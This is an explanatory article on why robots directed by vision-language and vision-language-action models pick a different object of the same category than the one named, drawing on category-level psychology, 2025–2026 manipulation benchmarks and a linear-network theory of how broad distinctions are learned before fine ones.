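# Why robots asked for a specific kind of object take another of the same category

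## Levels of category and the path from a name to a grasp

Some robots now take requests in ordinary language. When a person names an object, the robot's software has to link that name to one of the things its cameras show, a step researchers call grounding. Grounding can succeed for a broad category but fail for the kinds inside it. The robot then fetches a vehicle when someone asks for a bus or a fire engine, but it fetches the same one whichever they name. In this failure, called merging, the robot treats the members of a category as interchangeable.

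Suppose a robot faces a tray holding a toy fire engine, a toy bus, a toy car and a banana. Asked to "pick up the fire engine", it picks up the bus. The bus would have been a fair answer if the person had asked only for "the vehicle". At least four different faults can produce this mistake, and they need different repairs. Telling them apart requires some terms for kinds of object and a rough picture of how a request becomes a movement.

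### Vehicle, truck, fire engine

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) gives the standard account of the levels of everyday categories. It places the basic-level categories car, bus and truck under the superordinate category "vehicle", and subordinate categories such as sports car, city bus and pickup truck under those. Its table has no fire engine, but a fire engine is a kind of truck, so it belongs at the subordinate level. Of the names for the objects on the tray, "bus", "car" and "banana" are therefore basic-level and "fire engine" is subordinate. A robot that takes the bus when asked for the fire engine has failed to distinguish two kinds of vehicle. One that takes a toy pickup has failed to distinguish two kinds of truck, which is a finer mistake, and a robot that no longer makes the first mistake may still make the second.

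The basic level is the most general level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common. To find it, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of named objects, with a little over a minute for each name. After a panel of judges corrected the lists, vehicles in general shared only one attribute. Members of the basic-level categories (cars, buses and trucks) shared an average of 11.7 with others in their category, and members of the subordinate kinds shared 16.8. Most of what a name predicts about a vehicle is therefore gained in going from "vehicle" to "bus".

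In a second experiment in the same work, students described the body movements they make when they use each object, and the researchers counted the movements that several people listed at the same point in the sequence. For vehicles, the count was 1 at the superordinate level, 18.0 at the basic level and 18.2 at the subordinate level. People handle a pickup much as they handle any truck. The students imagined using real vehicles, so the numbers do not carry over to lifting toys from a tray. The pattern still points to a problem with training robots on recorded movements, because if the hand does the same thing for two kinds of object, the movement contains almost no information about which kind it was.

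The basic level varies across objects and people. Rosch and colleagues had expected maple, trout and eagle to be basic, but their students treated tree, fish and bird that way. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts have the most information about their subject one level further down.

Vision-language models (VLMs), networks that learn from images and text and can match or describe them, show a preference similar to the human one. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two small open models to describe the main subject of 28,250 pictures in minimal words. The basic-level word appeared in 60% of one model's answers and 52% of the other's. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the shares fell to 54% and 49%, though the expert prompt also used up part of a 30-token limit on the answer, which may account for some of the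 drop. The study tested only naming, so a model that calls a picture "truck" may well be able to pick out the fire engine when asked, but a robot that relies on the model's own labels gets only the word "truck" for that object.

### A system built from separate parts

One way to build a robot that acts on a description is to chain together a detector that finds the objects, a planner that works out the movements and a controller that carries them out. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular system of this kind in enough detail to trace an object's name through it.

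A camera on the robot's wrist takes one stereo picture of the scene. One branch of the software estimates depth, builds a cloud of 3D points and proposes places where the gripper could close, without identifying the objects. The other branch sends the picture and the request to a VLM, which returns a label and a bounding box for each object, together with a goal in a simple formal notation, where On(a, b) means that object a should end up on object b. A segmentation model then traces the outline of each object inside its box, and the software assigns every proposed grasp to the nearest object. The planner searches for a sequence of collision-free movements that reaches the goal, moving obstacles aside if necessary. The controller follows that plan without taking another picture.

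Only the call to the VLM uses the object's name. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with the request "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", in a scene that also contains Goldfish and Cheez-It crackers. The robot has to choose between kinds within one category, and the VLM matches the words to the two correct packets. If it had matched them to the Cheez-Its, the later steps would have delivered the Cheez-Its in the same way.

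Other detectors find the named object by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image or a text. The software computes an embedding *t* for the words "fire engine" and an embedding *v*ᵢ for each object in view, then selects the object whose *v*ᵢ is most similar to *t*. If training has merged the embeddings of fire engine, bus and car, leaving them almost identical, their similarity scores are nearly equal, and a shadow or a change of camera angle determines which one is selected. The banana's score stays far lower.

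Because the parts are separate, engineers can often say which one failed. Shen and colleagues ran 173 trials and traced 31 of the 55 failures to grasping, 13 to errors in the reconstructed shapes, 6 to the VLM and 5 to the planner. Only the six VLM failures could involve a misunderstood name, and the count does not separate wrong labels from badly drawn boxes.

### One network from words to movement

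A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such joints to inspect. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that takes images and language instructions and directly generates control commands. This definition excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. A VLA is one kind of policy, a learned function from camera images, robot state and an instruction to movements. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) writes a policy as π(*a* | *o*, *l*), a probability distribution over actions *a* given observations *o* and an instruction *l*.

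Google's RT-2, from 2023, gave the type its name. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how it runs. The model receives a camera image and a prompt asking what action the robot should take to carry out the request. It outputs a string of numbers, which the robot converts into the gripper's position, angle and degree of opening. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one task. In Google's previous design, a large VLM wrote short English commands for a smaller model to execute, so an engineer could see which object each command named, but RT-2 outputs only numbers.

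Google made RT-2 by fine-tuning a VLM, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. People produced that data by steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

Newer VLAs keep this recipe and change the output stage. In the model that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, present, a VLM with about 4 billion parameters takes in the images, the positions of the robot's joints and the prompt. A smaller network, the "action expert", draws on the VLM's internal signals and generates a short chunk of future movement in one go. Training maximises, on average over the recorded data,

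log π(*a*ₜ:ₜ₊ₕ | *o*ₜ₋ₜ′:ₜ, *C*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ:ₜ₊ₕ is the chunk of movement that the robot actually made, *o*ₜ₋ₜ′:ₜ is what its sensors recently recorded and *C*ₜ is the prompt. In words: make the recorded movement as probable as possible. The formula has no separate term for choosing the right object. Suppose every demonstration on a tray like this one ends at the fire engine. Then a network that drops the words altogether can do just as well on that data as one that uses them.

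Some systems now combine the two designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's current system, in which a VLM works out the steps of a task and a VLA carries them out. The specific name of an object can therefore be lost at either stage. If the VLM changes "fire engine" to "truck" in the step it passes along, even a perfect VLA cannot recover the original request.

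### Four errors that look alike

Every object on the tray other than the one requested is a distractor. The bus and the car are same-category distractors, like the two extra bottles that the tests in *Sight* (2026) add to a bottle-holding task. The banana is a distractor from another category, used here mainly for diagnosis.

A robot that merges kinds uses only the category in the request, so when asked for the toy fire engine, it may take any toy vehicle. A robot that ignores the instruction reaches for whichever object its training has made habitual, or for no particular object, and would do the same with a blank request. A robot that confuses lookalikes might take a long yellow toy bus when asked for the banana, although the two belong to different categories. Repainting the bus should fix that error, but it does not help a robot that has merged all vehicles. Lastly, a robot may choose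 the right object but fail to grasp it, for instance when the gripper slides off the fire engine and picks up the bus.

How often a robot takes each object can show whether it merges the members of a category or ignores the request. Suppose it is asked for the fire engine from among three vehicles and a banana. A robot that knows only "vehicle" and picks a vehicle at random is right 1/3 of the time and never takes the banana. A robot that ignores the words and picks any object at random is right 1/4 of the time and takes the banana 1/4 of the time. Because the success rates are so close, telling the two robots apart by success alone needs more than two hundred trials by the usual statistical standards. Counting how often each takes the banana needs far fewer, since a robot picking at random from all four objects would avoid it ten times in a row with probability (3/4)¹⁰, about 6%, and sixteen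 times in a row with probability 1%.

That shortcut fails when the robot takes the same object whatever the instruction. A robot that always takes the fire engine never touches the banana either, and it scores 100% as long as every request is for the fire engine.

| How the robot chooses | Right when asked for the fire engine | Right when asked for the bus | Right when asked for the banana | Average over all four requests |
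|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges vehicles, picks one at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Merges vehicles, favours the fire engine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ignores the words, picks at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ignores the words, favours the fire engine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

On any tray, the average success rate is the same whether or not the robot has a favourite object. If there are *k* objects and each is requested once, a robot that ignores the words averages 1/*k*, and one that distinguishes *m* categories but not the objects within them averages *m*/*k*.

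Robots do sometimes have fixed favourites. In the laboratory tests of *Labference* (2026), fine-tuned VLAs had to pick the standard weight that matched a required mass, and observers saw them repeatedly pick the same weight even when the required mass changed. The objects were all weights, distinguished by a number rather than by the name of a kind. The observations don't show whether the VLAs favoured a particular weight or a place on the table.

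*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem by restoring the same starting scene, requesting each candidate object in turn, and counting the scene as a pass only if the robot follows every request. A robot that always picks the same object can never pass. On the tray, a robot that ignored the words and picked at random would pass once in 256 tries, and one that recognised a request for a vehicle but picked among the vehicles at random would pass once in 27. A separate study of two policies in the same paper also swapped the positions of a red and a blue object, to distinguish a preference for a colour from a preference for a position. The scenes include blocks that differ in colour, size or position, so the test as run mainly shows whether the words change the robot's choice at all.

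The result also depends on which new request the tester picks. In a test that Gao and colleagues call noun grounding, the instruction switches to another object already in the scene, for example from "pick carrot" to "pick knife". A robot that treats all vegetables as the same would pass this test. To detect that kind of merging, the tester has to switch between objects in the same category, such as from a fire engine to a bus.

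All this assumes that an observer can tell which object the robot chose, which a success score alone doesn't show. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, used the same grasping task for every instruction and varied only which household object was the target. They recorded whether the robot ended up holding the right object, whether it grasped anything at all, and whether the gripper finished within 5 cm of the target. A robot that often grasps something but seldom the right object has trouble choosing. If the gripper regularly ends up empty beside the right object, the robot more likely has trouble gripping, unless it has only learned roughly where that object usually is.

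*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) sorted a sample of attempts by hand into success, wrong object, failed grasp, collision with clutter and no attempt. Wrong-object picks became a dominant failure as distractors crowded the target, though the distractors were not chosen to share its category. First contact can also give a wrong idea of which object the robot was reaching for. In 15 of 21 successful episodes where Li and colleagues recorded first contact with a wrong object, that object moved less than 5 cm, so the robot had probably just brushed past it. They therefore also record the first object that the robot moves by at least 5 cm.

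Li and colleagues concede that a grasp on the wrong object does not show whether the robot misperceived the candidates or disregarded the instruction. Asking for every object in turn helps narrow this down, because a robot that takes the banana when asked for it, and only then, must be using the words somehow. But this test does not show where the system stops distinguishing the fire engine from the bus. Their image embeddings may already coincide, or the network may represent them differently and still produce the same movement for both.

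## Measured cases of robots choosing the wrong object

When robots fail in a crowded scene, they have often picked up the wrong object. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count these errors or describe them in detail. The confused objects mostly differ in colour, size or position, or belong to different categories. The counts therefore show how much robots rely on the words of a request, but only some help show whether robots fail to tell apart objects in the same category.

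### Wrong grasps in cluttered scenes

Extra objects make robots worse at tasks they can otherwise do. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) used 6,000 simulated scenes built around six simple tasks, such as lifting a Coke can or moving a spoon, with up to 12 household objects scattered around the target. It excluded scenes where the clutter hid more than half of the target. The three VLAs that attempted all six tasks succeeded in 59%, 71% and 74% of attempts in the original scenes, but in only 24%, 47% and 48% in the cluttered ones. One of the three, π0 from Physical Intelligence, was also tested on a real arm in 216 scenes with up to 16 distractors. It sometimes confused the target with another object even when the scene held only one distractor.

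Two of the wrong grasps in simulation are specific enough to compare with the fire engine and the bus. In one, the robot took a screwdriver instead of a spoon, which has a similar long, thin shape. In the other, it took a can of Spam instead of a can of 7UP, although, as Rasouli and colleagues point out, the Spam can is blue and box-shaped and the 7UP can is green and cylindrical. The robot may have treated all cans as the same, or it may have ignored the request, and the example alone can't show which. The study doesn't count wrong grasps separately from collisions and other failures to reach the target. It also left out distractors that would have made a request ambiguous, which may have excluded some of the objects most closely related to the target.

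Guru and colleagues found that policies acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time in cluttered simulated scenes. That figure includes wrong objects of all kinds, not just those of the same category as the target. None of the policies had trained on the tasks, and the best of them lifted a partly hidden target in only 18% of 1,000 scenes. Success fell by more than half when five or more objects stood near the target. The modular system TiPToP did almost twice as well as the best policy but also performed worse in clutter, so the problem isn't limited to policies that go straight from images to movements.

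The largest count comes from *ManipScope*, where Li and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) on a simulated two-armed robot. Eleven of its scenes require the robot to pick one object from several by colour, size or position. Each checkpoint attempted each of these scenes 100 times, and 9,587 of the 13,200 attempts failed. In 84.6% of the failures, the robot moved a distractor (an object it was not asked to pick) by at least 5 cm. It moved only the target in 3.0% and nothing in 12.4%.

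A robot can knock a distractor aside without choosing it, so the researchers repeated 2,400 attempts with ten of the checkpoints and recorded what the grippers did. They counted a grasp only if both fingers touched the object, the gripper had closed by at least a tenth of its range, and the object then moved with the gripper. By this definition, the robot grasped a wrong object in 83% of the failed attempts and 6% of the successful ones.

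Some of those successes are doubtful. In one scene, a robot with two arms is asked for either a brown or a green bottle, and it can take both. A trial counted as a success as long as the requested bottle moved further than the other one. In 119 of the 574 successes, the wrong bottle had also moved by at least 5 cm. If those don't count as successes, the success rate drops from 48% to 38%.

### The same scene with a different request

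In one *ManipScope* scene, the robot is asked for the smaller of two blocks. The twelve checkpoints succeeded in 77% of attempts, but this does not show that they understand the word "smaller", because a robot that always prefers the smaller block would do just as well. Repeating the same request would not reveal such a preference. Asking for the larger block in a separate scene would not settle the matter either, since that scene might be harder for some other reason.

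Li and colleagues avoid both problems by requesting every candidate in turn from the same restored starting state. They also keep the random seed the same, so only the wording of the request can explain a change in the robot's choice.

The test used ten scenes with two to four candidate objects each. Ten checkpoints and ten starting states per scene give 1,000 cases, and the robots followed every request in 39 of them (3.9%). These figures omit two other checkpoints, one that had learned to respond to task names instead of sentences and one that could hardly do the tasks it was trained on.

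A robot that picked an object at random, regardless of the request, would score higher than the real policies. With *k* objects, it would follow all *k* requests with probability (1/*k*)ᵏ, which is 25% for two objects, 3.7% for three and 0.4% for four. The average over the ten scenes is 16%. The real policies score lower because they often move the same object first whatever the request. They did this in 68% of the cases, about twice as often as a robot choosing at random would.

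The requests themselves were not too hard. An agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 to operate the robot through software tools followed every request in 44 of 50 cases (88%). However, the agent is too slow to simply replace a policy, since GPT-6 Astra averaged about twelve minutes per attempt in the benchmark's main test.

Preferences are clearest in scenes with two candidate objects, where the robots follow one request but not its opposite. Each figure below is the number of runs out of 100 in which the robot moved the requested object first.

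| Difference between the two objects | Request that matched the preference | Opposite request |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the block | Smaller: 89 | Larger: 8 |
| Position of the block | Next to the plate: 99 | On the plate: 2 |
| Position of the cup | Next to the tray: 80 | On the tray: 12 |
| Colour of the block, requested by negation | Not blue: 72 | Not red: 11 |

The benchmark's ordinary success rates follow the same pattern. Robots succeed 77% of the time in the scene where they are asked for the smaller block, and 1.2% of the time in the one where they are asked for the block on the plate. In both scenes they were mostly taking the object they preferred, so the difference doesn't show that they understand size but not position.

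None of the ten scenes requires the robot to tell one kind of object from another. Li and colleagues swapped object names in a smaller test on LIBERO, an older set of simulated tasks, but each name was paired with the place where the object had stood in training.

### Where the preferences come from

The robots might have reverted to old habits because the scene was unfamiliar, so Li and colleagues repeated the test on the tasks that the policies had trained on. When told to pick up the blue block, five of the six checkpoints that qualified for this comparison never moved it first in 100 runs, and moved the red block first in 99. The scripted demonstrations for these tasks always begin with the red block.

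In another training task, the demonstrations begin with the smallest of three blocks. Before the test, the researchers recorded a prediction that the policies would start with the smallest block whatever the request. When asked for the largest block, eight checkpoints moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and moved the smallest first in 145. In 112 of those runs, they went on to complete the training task by arranging all the blocks by size, although they had not been asked to. The smallest block may also be the easiest to grip, which could be another explanation for this result. Ease of gripping is a less likely explanation in the case of the red block.

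Lack of skill explains little of this. Nine of the ten checkpoints succeeded in at least 70% of attempts on at least nine of ten related training tasks. But in the block tasks these scenes are based on, every instruction was a paraphrase of one fixed goal, so a policy could learn the tasks perfectly without using the words to choose a block. The results therefore apply to policies trained on this collection of demonstrations, RoboTwin 2.0, and all the results come from simulation.

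Even so, two checkpoints learned to follow colour. In a scene with a red, a green and a blue block, LingBot-VA followed all three requests from all ten starting states, and π0.5, a successor to π0, did so from six. Their developers report training both on the same RoboTwin demonstrations as seven of the other checkpoints. A policy can therefore learn to follow the words from those demonstrations, even though they make the words easy to ignore.

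LingBot-VA and π0.5 learned to follow only a narrow range of requests. With a smaller and a larger block, LingBot-VA followed both requests from two of ten states and π0.5 from one. With three sizes, neither followed all the requests from any state. Over all ten scenes, LingBot-VA followed every request in 17% of cases and π0.5 in 8%. A policy that responds to "red" may still fail on "larger", and neither result shows how it would respond to "fire engine".

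Researchers tested π0.5 and another policy, Motus, on scenes containing a red and a blue object, requesting each object in turn. Motus succeeded in 40% of individual trials but followed both requests in only 1 of 40 pairs, compared with 29 of 40 for π0.5. Motus also generates a video predicting what will happen next. In all 77 predictions that the researchers could read, the gripper approached the object that the robot later touched, and in 46 of them that object was the wrong one. This suggests that the wrong choice was made before the arm reached the object, in which case better control of the arm would not have helped. Letting the GPT-6 agent choose the object and leaving only the grasp to the policy did help in a small trial with a different checkpoint.

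### When a name leads to a place

A policy can also associate an object's name with the part of the table where that object usually stood in training. Emukpere and colleagues found this in simulation with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen. They fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA, and ran 100 attempts for each result.

When each object stayed within its own 4 by 6 cm patch, SmolVLA grasped the right one 90% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers placed each object in three of five patches during training, then tested it in the other two. Training included every object and every patch, but not those combinations. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 44% on familiar combinations to zero on new ones. On the new ones, it still grasped something in 31% of attempts, but its gripper finished near the named object in only 2%, down from 100% on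 familiar ones.

This result distinguishes gripping from choosing fairly clearly, because the objects, the robot and the amount of movement stayed the same. A success rate for familiar combinations would not have revealed the problem. Naming each object in turn may not reveal it either, since a policy that has learned only places can follow every request as long as each object is where it was in training.

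The evidence is weaker for scenes where objects could be anywhere on the table. SmolVLA succeeded in 2% of attempts, and did no better when trained on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000. π0.5 reached 6% with the larger set. Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures with several objects to choosing rather than gripping. But even with a single object on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts. If it had the same skill at gripping but chose at random among five objects, it would succeed about 3% of the time, close to the observed 2%. So the low score probably reflects both random choice and poor gripping.

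The apple and the orange are both fruit, so they are this study's closest equivalent to the fire engine and the bus. If the policy didn't distinguish between kinds of fruit, a robot asked for the apple would take the orange more often than the mug. The results can't show whether this happened, because they combine all five objects.

### Distractors from the same category

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares distractors from other categories with distractors from the target's own category, using a separate simulated test for each. The first test surrounds the target with five objects from other categories. The second uses two objects from the same category that differ from the target in colour, size, shape or material. The second therefore tests attributes, although a difference in shape can come close to a difference in kind.

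The researchers fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and then ran 100 new attempts for each result. They recorded separately whether the gripper came close to the right object and whether the robot lifted it. The first measure better reflects which object the robot chose. By that measure, the policies did about as well with distractors from the target's category as with distractors from other categories. π0.5 came close to the right object in 81% of attempts with same-category distractors and 82% with the others, while GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's policy, did so in 76% of attempts with either kind.

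These percentages make the results of the second test look too good compared with the first, because a robot that picks at random is right one time in three among three objects but only one time in six among six. To correct roughly for this, suppose a policy identifies the right object in a share *q* of attempts and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all *n* objects. It then reaches the right one with probability *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*, so *q* = (*p* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*).

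| Policy | Reached target, other categories | Reached target, same category | Corrected, other categories | Corrected, same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 44% | 21% | 16% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 81% | 78% | 72% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76% | 76% | 71% | 64% |
| Motus | 41% | 69% | 29% | 54% |

After the correction, three of the four policies do slightly worse with distractors from the same category, and Motus does much better. The three small differences are hard to distinguish from noise, because uncorrected scores varied by up to five percentage points between repeated runs of the benchmark. The correction also treats each attempt as a single choice, although a gripper can pass close to the target on its way to another object. On this evidence, policies trained on such requests can often distinguish members of one category by their attributes.

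π0 is the exception. A policy that knew only the category would reach the right object in a third of the attempts in the second test, and π0's 44% is not far above that. A policy that ignored the words would also get a third, however. The scene contains nothing like the banana to separate the two explanations.

Requests that identified the target by its position were harder. In another test with a different robot arm, the scene held a target, a second object of the same category and a reference object, and the request had the form "pick the mug left of the bowl". The four policies reached the target in 36%, 46%, 50% and 51% of attempts. A robot that recognised the category and then chose at random between the two objects in it would score 50%. The scores fit merging well but don't prove it, because the study doesn't report how often the policies went for the reference object instead.

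Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 in 100 scenes with objects from different categories, changing the request while keeping each scene fixed. π0.5 reached the original target in 74% of attempts and a newly named one in 72%, so the change in wording clearly redirected it. But it didn't need a valid request to start grasping. When the researchers left the instruction blank or named an object that was not there, it still went for an object almost every time and lifted it in about two thirds of attempts. π0.5 appears to follow instructions much better here than in most *ManipScope* scenes. One likely reason is that the *InstructMove* training scenes require the robot to use the instruction, although the two studies also differ in their objects and robots.

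The same researchers tested π0.5 on a real two-armed robot with five possible targets, each surrounded by at least five distractors that looked similar or were related in meaning. After training on 200 real demonstrations, it reached the right object in 19 of 50 attempts and lifted it in 11. Adding 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised these figures to 34 and 18. The improvement in reaching is too large to attribute to chance. But the test mixes lookalikes with related objects, so the results don't show which kind of distractor the extra data helped with.

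### Right kind, wrong colour

*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake made by REAL, a VLM with 8 billion parameters that directs a mobile robot by calling tools for navigation, detection and picking. In a simulated home, REAL was asked for a round, white alarm clock with two bells on top. It went to the correct table and ran the detector for the category "clock". The detector marked two alarm clocks, one blue and one white, and REAL picked up the blue one.

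The agent searched only by category, and the detector correctly returned matching objects. The VLM then failed to apply the rest of the description. Both objects were alarm clocks, so the error was in colour, not kind. The same process could also select the wrong kind of object, for example if an agent searched for "truck" and then had to find the fire engine among the results.

Mi and colleagues reviewed 100 of the robot's attempts by hand and found 53 failures. They attributed 25 of these to confusing objects, the most common cause. That count includes cases where the robot took the right object to the wrong piece of furniture, so it picked the wrong object in fewer than 25 attempts.

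Their benchmark also has one set of tasks with only misleading furniture and another that adds distractors from the target's own category. The trained agent succeeded in 58% of the first set and 34% of the second. Among larger VLMs without this training, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 82% to 39% and GPT-5 from 68% to 30%, though newer models have since replaced both. The two sets contain different tasks, so the extra distractors may not account for the whole drop. In a trial of 60 attempts across three types of task on a real robot, the agent completed every attempt that included same-category distractors. The simulated error rate therefore does not carry over directly to a real robot, possibly because the real rooms had fewer or more distinct distractors.

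In a small experiment in *ManipScope*, a robot could choose an object of the wrong colour or the wrong category in the same scene. The request named both a colour and a category, as in "Raise the brown coffee box", and the candidates included soap as well as boxes. Li and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each of five policies and recorded which object the robot touched first. It was the right object in 12 of 25 attempts, one of the right category but the wrong colour in 8, and one of the right colour but the wrong category in 5.

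If the policies had recognised only the category, the last number should have been close to zero. The difference between 8 and 5 is small enough to be chance, and some first touches may have been accidental. The policies show no clear sign of merging, since in this scene they were about as likely to get the category wrong as the colour.

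## How learning without labels groups similar objects

Tests on robots don't establish how often they treat two kinds of object as one, but theory gives a reason to expect that they sometimes do. A network can learn from examples without anyone telling it which objects are vehicles and which are fruit. It groups things that share many features, and it separates very different groups before similar ones. If training ends partway, the network may tell vehicles from fruit but not buses from trucks.

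### Why broad differences come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked this out exactly for a simple kind of network. The network receives a vector *x* that identifies an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's features, such as the ability to fly. One matrix of weights turns *x* into an internal representation *h* = *W*¹*x*, and a second turns *h* into a prediction *ŷ* = *W*²*h*. After each example, training adjusts both matrices slightly to reduce the squared difference between *ŷ* and the item's actual features *y*.

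What the network learns depends on the input-output correlation matrix Σ, the average of *yx*ᵀ over all the examples. Each entry records how strongly one feature goes with one item. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns called modes:

Σ = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, *v* gives the items involved, *u* gives the features that go with them, and the singular value *s* measures how much of the data the mode accounts for. In Saxe and colleagues' example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates the animals from the plants, and modes with smaller *s* separate the canary from the salmon and the rose from the oak.

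Let *a* be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. It starts near zero and grows according to

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the adjustment to each layer is proportional to the strength of the other layer, and both start out weak. It then speeds up, and levels off as *a* approaches *s*. The result is an S-shaped curve,

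*a*(*t*) = *s*e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the starting strength. A mode that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its final strength after a time of about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε). Apart from the logarithm, then, a mode three times as strong takes a third of the time.

This result requires two layers of weights. With a single layer, the time to learn a mode is τ ln(*s*/ε), so the network learns all the modes at nearly the same time.

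When items form a hierarchy, broader distinctions have larger singular values. A two-layer network therefore learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation, and many think children's concepts develop in the same order. Rogers and McClelland had already seen it in 2004 in simulations of a more complex, nonlinear network.

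### A worked example with two vehicles and two fruits

Suppose a network learns about a bus, a truck, an apple and a pear. The bus and the truck share four features (wheels, windows, headlights and an engine), and the apple and the pear share four others (skin, seeds, a stem and a sweet taste). Each item also has one feature of its own: rows of seats for the bus, a cargo bed for the truck, a round shape for the apple and a tapered one for the pear.

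Each vehicle has five features, four of them in common with the other. The overlaps between the two feature lists form the matrix

[5 4; 4 5]

whose eigenvalues are 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 − 4 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these, 3 and 1. The mode with value 3 stands for what the vehicles have in common, and the mode with value 1 for the contrast between bus and truck. The same calculation gives 3 and 1 for the fruit. Averaging over the examples multiplies all four values by the same factor, which only changes the unit of time.

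The contrast between bus and truck therefore takes about three times as long to learn as the category. The logarithm reduces this ratio a little. If every mode starts at 0.001, the category modes reach half their final strength at *t* = 1.33τ and the finer modes at 3.45τ, which is 2.6 times as long. Between these times, the network correctly predicts the features that vehicles share but mixes up those that distinguish buses from trucks.

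| | At *t* = 2τ | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the vehicle mode | 2.95 | 3 |
| Strength of the bus–truck contrast | 0.05 | 1 |
| Prediction that the bus has wheels | 0.98 | 1 |
| Prediction that the bus has rows of seats | 0.52 | 1 |
| Prediction that the bus has a cargo bed | 0.47 | 0 |

The network predicts that a bus has a cargo bed, though no example showed a bus with one, because trucks have cargo beds and the network so far represents the two vehicles almost as a single item. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's belief that worms have bones. The error grows while the network learns the category that buses and trucks share, then shrinks as it learns how they differ.

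Names can spread in the same way. If someone teaches the network a new fact about item *i*, and training changes only the weights that lead from the internal representation to that fact, the network extends the fact to another item *j* with strength *h*ᵢ·*h*ⱼ/‖*h*ᵢ‖². If the new fact is the name "bus", taught at *t* = 2τ, the network applies it to the bus with strength 1, to the truck with 0.97 and to the apple with 0. With scores that close, a robot that picks the highest could easily take the truck. After full training, the truck's score falls to 0.5, which leaves a much safer margin.

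How long the finer contrast lags behind depends on how many features the vehicles share and how many each has of its own. With *n* shared features and *m* individual features per vehicle, the singular values are √(2*n* + *m*) and √*m*. If each vehicle had four individual features instead of one, the ratio between the singular values would fall from 3 to 1.7.

The attribute counts that Rosch and colleagues collected give a rough idea of where the longest delay in learning might fall for real vehicles. For two basic-level categories of vehicle with two kinds in each, the counts for the three levels (1, 11.7 and 16.8) produce singular values of about 5.5 for vehicles as a whole, 5.1 for bus against truck, and 2.3 for one kind of truck against another. A network trained on such attribute lists would separate buses from trucks almost as soon as it recognised vehicles, but would need more than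 twice as long to separate fire engines from pickups. The estimate is rough because a camera cannot see many of the attributes that people list.

### Stopping early, too little capacity and too much noise

In the worked example, the network eventually learns the finer distinction if training continues. If training stops between 1.33τ and 3.45τ, the network largely merges the two kinds in each category, and this is hard to see from its overall error. The squared singular values sum to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20, and the two category modes account for 18, so a network that cannot tell a bus from a truck or an apple from a pear has already captured 90% of what there is to learn. An engineer who stops training when the error curve flattens could easily stop in this interval.

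Limited capacity makes the merging permanent. A network with only two units in its internal representation can hold only two modes, and it makes the smallest error by keeping the two strongest. No matter how long it trains, it predicts rows of seats and a cargo bed with strength 0.5 each for both vehicles.

Noise can also hide a group altogether. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of *K*ₒ objects that tend to have the same *K*_f features, within a larger collection of *N*ₒ objects and *N*_f features. They define its coherence as

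*C* = SNR × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is (*p* − *q*)²/(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *p* is the probability that a member has one of the category's features and *q* is the probability that a feature occurs elsewhere. If *C* is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all.

Among 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, with an SNR of 1, a group of 40 objects with 40 common features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can find it. A group of 20 objects with 20 common features has a coherence of 0.32, which is too low for the network to find it. The formula applies to separate categories, not to kinds nested inside them, but the same problem probably affects both. A kind has fewer members than its category and fewer features that set it apart, so the network is more likely to miss it in the noise.

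### Where real networks differ

The equations describe a linear network that learns gradually from small random weights. They also assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, so that a bus is no more like a truck than like an apple before learning begins. Real networks are nonlinear, and pictures of buses and trucks resemble each other from the start. That resemblance would probably further delay learning to tell them apart, because they differ in only a small part of the input. The linear network is also given the identity of each item, whereas a robot has to work out which of its camera images show the same thing.

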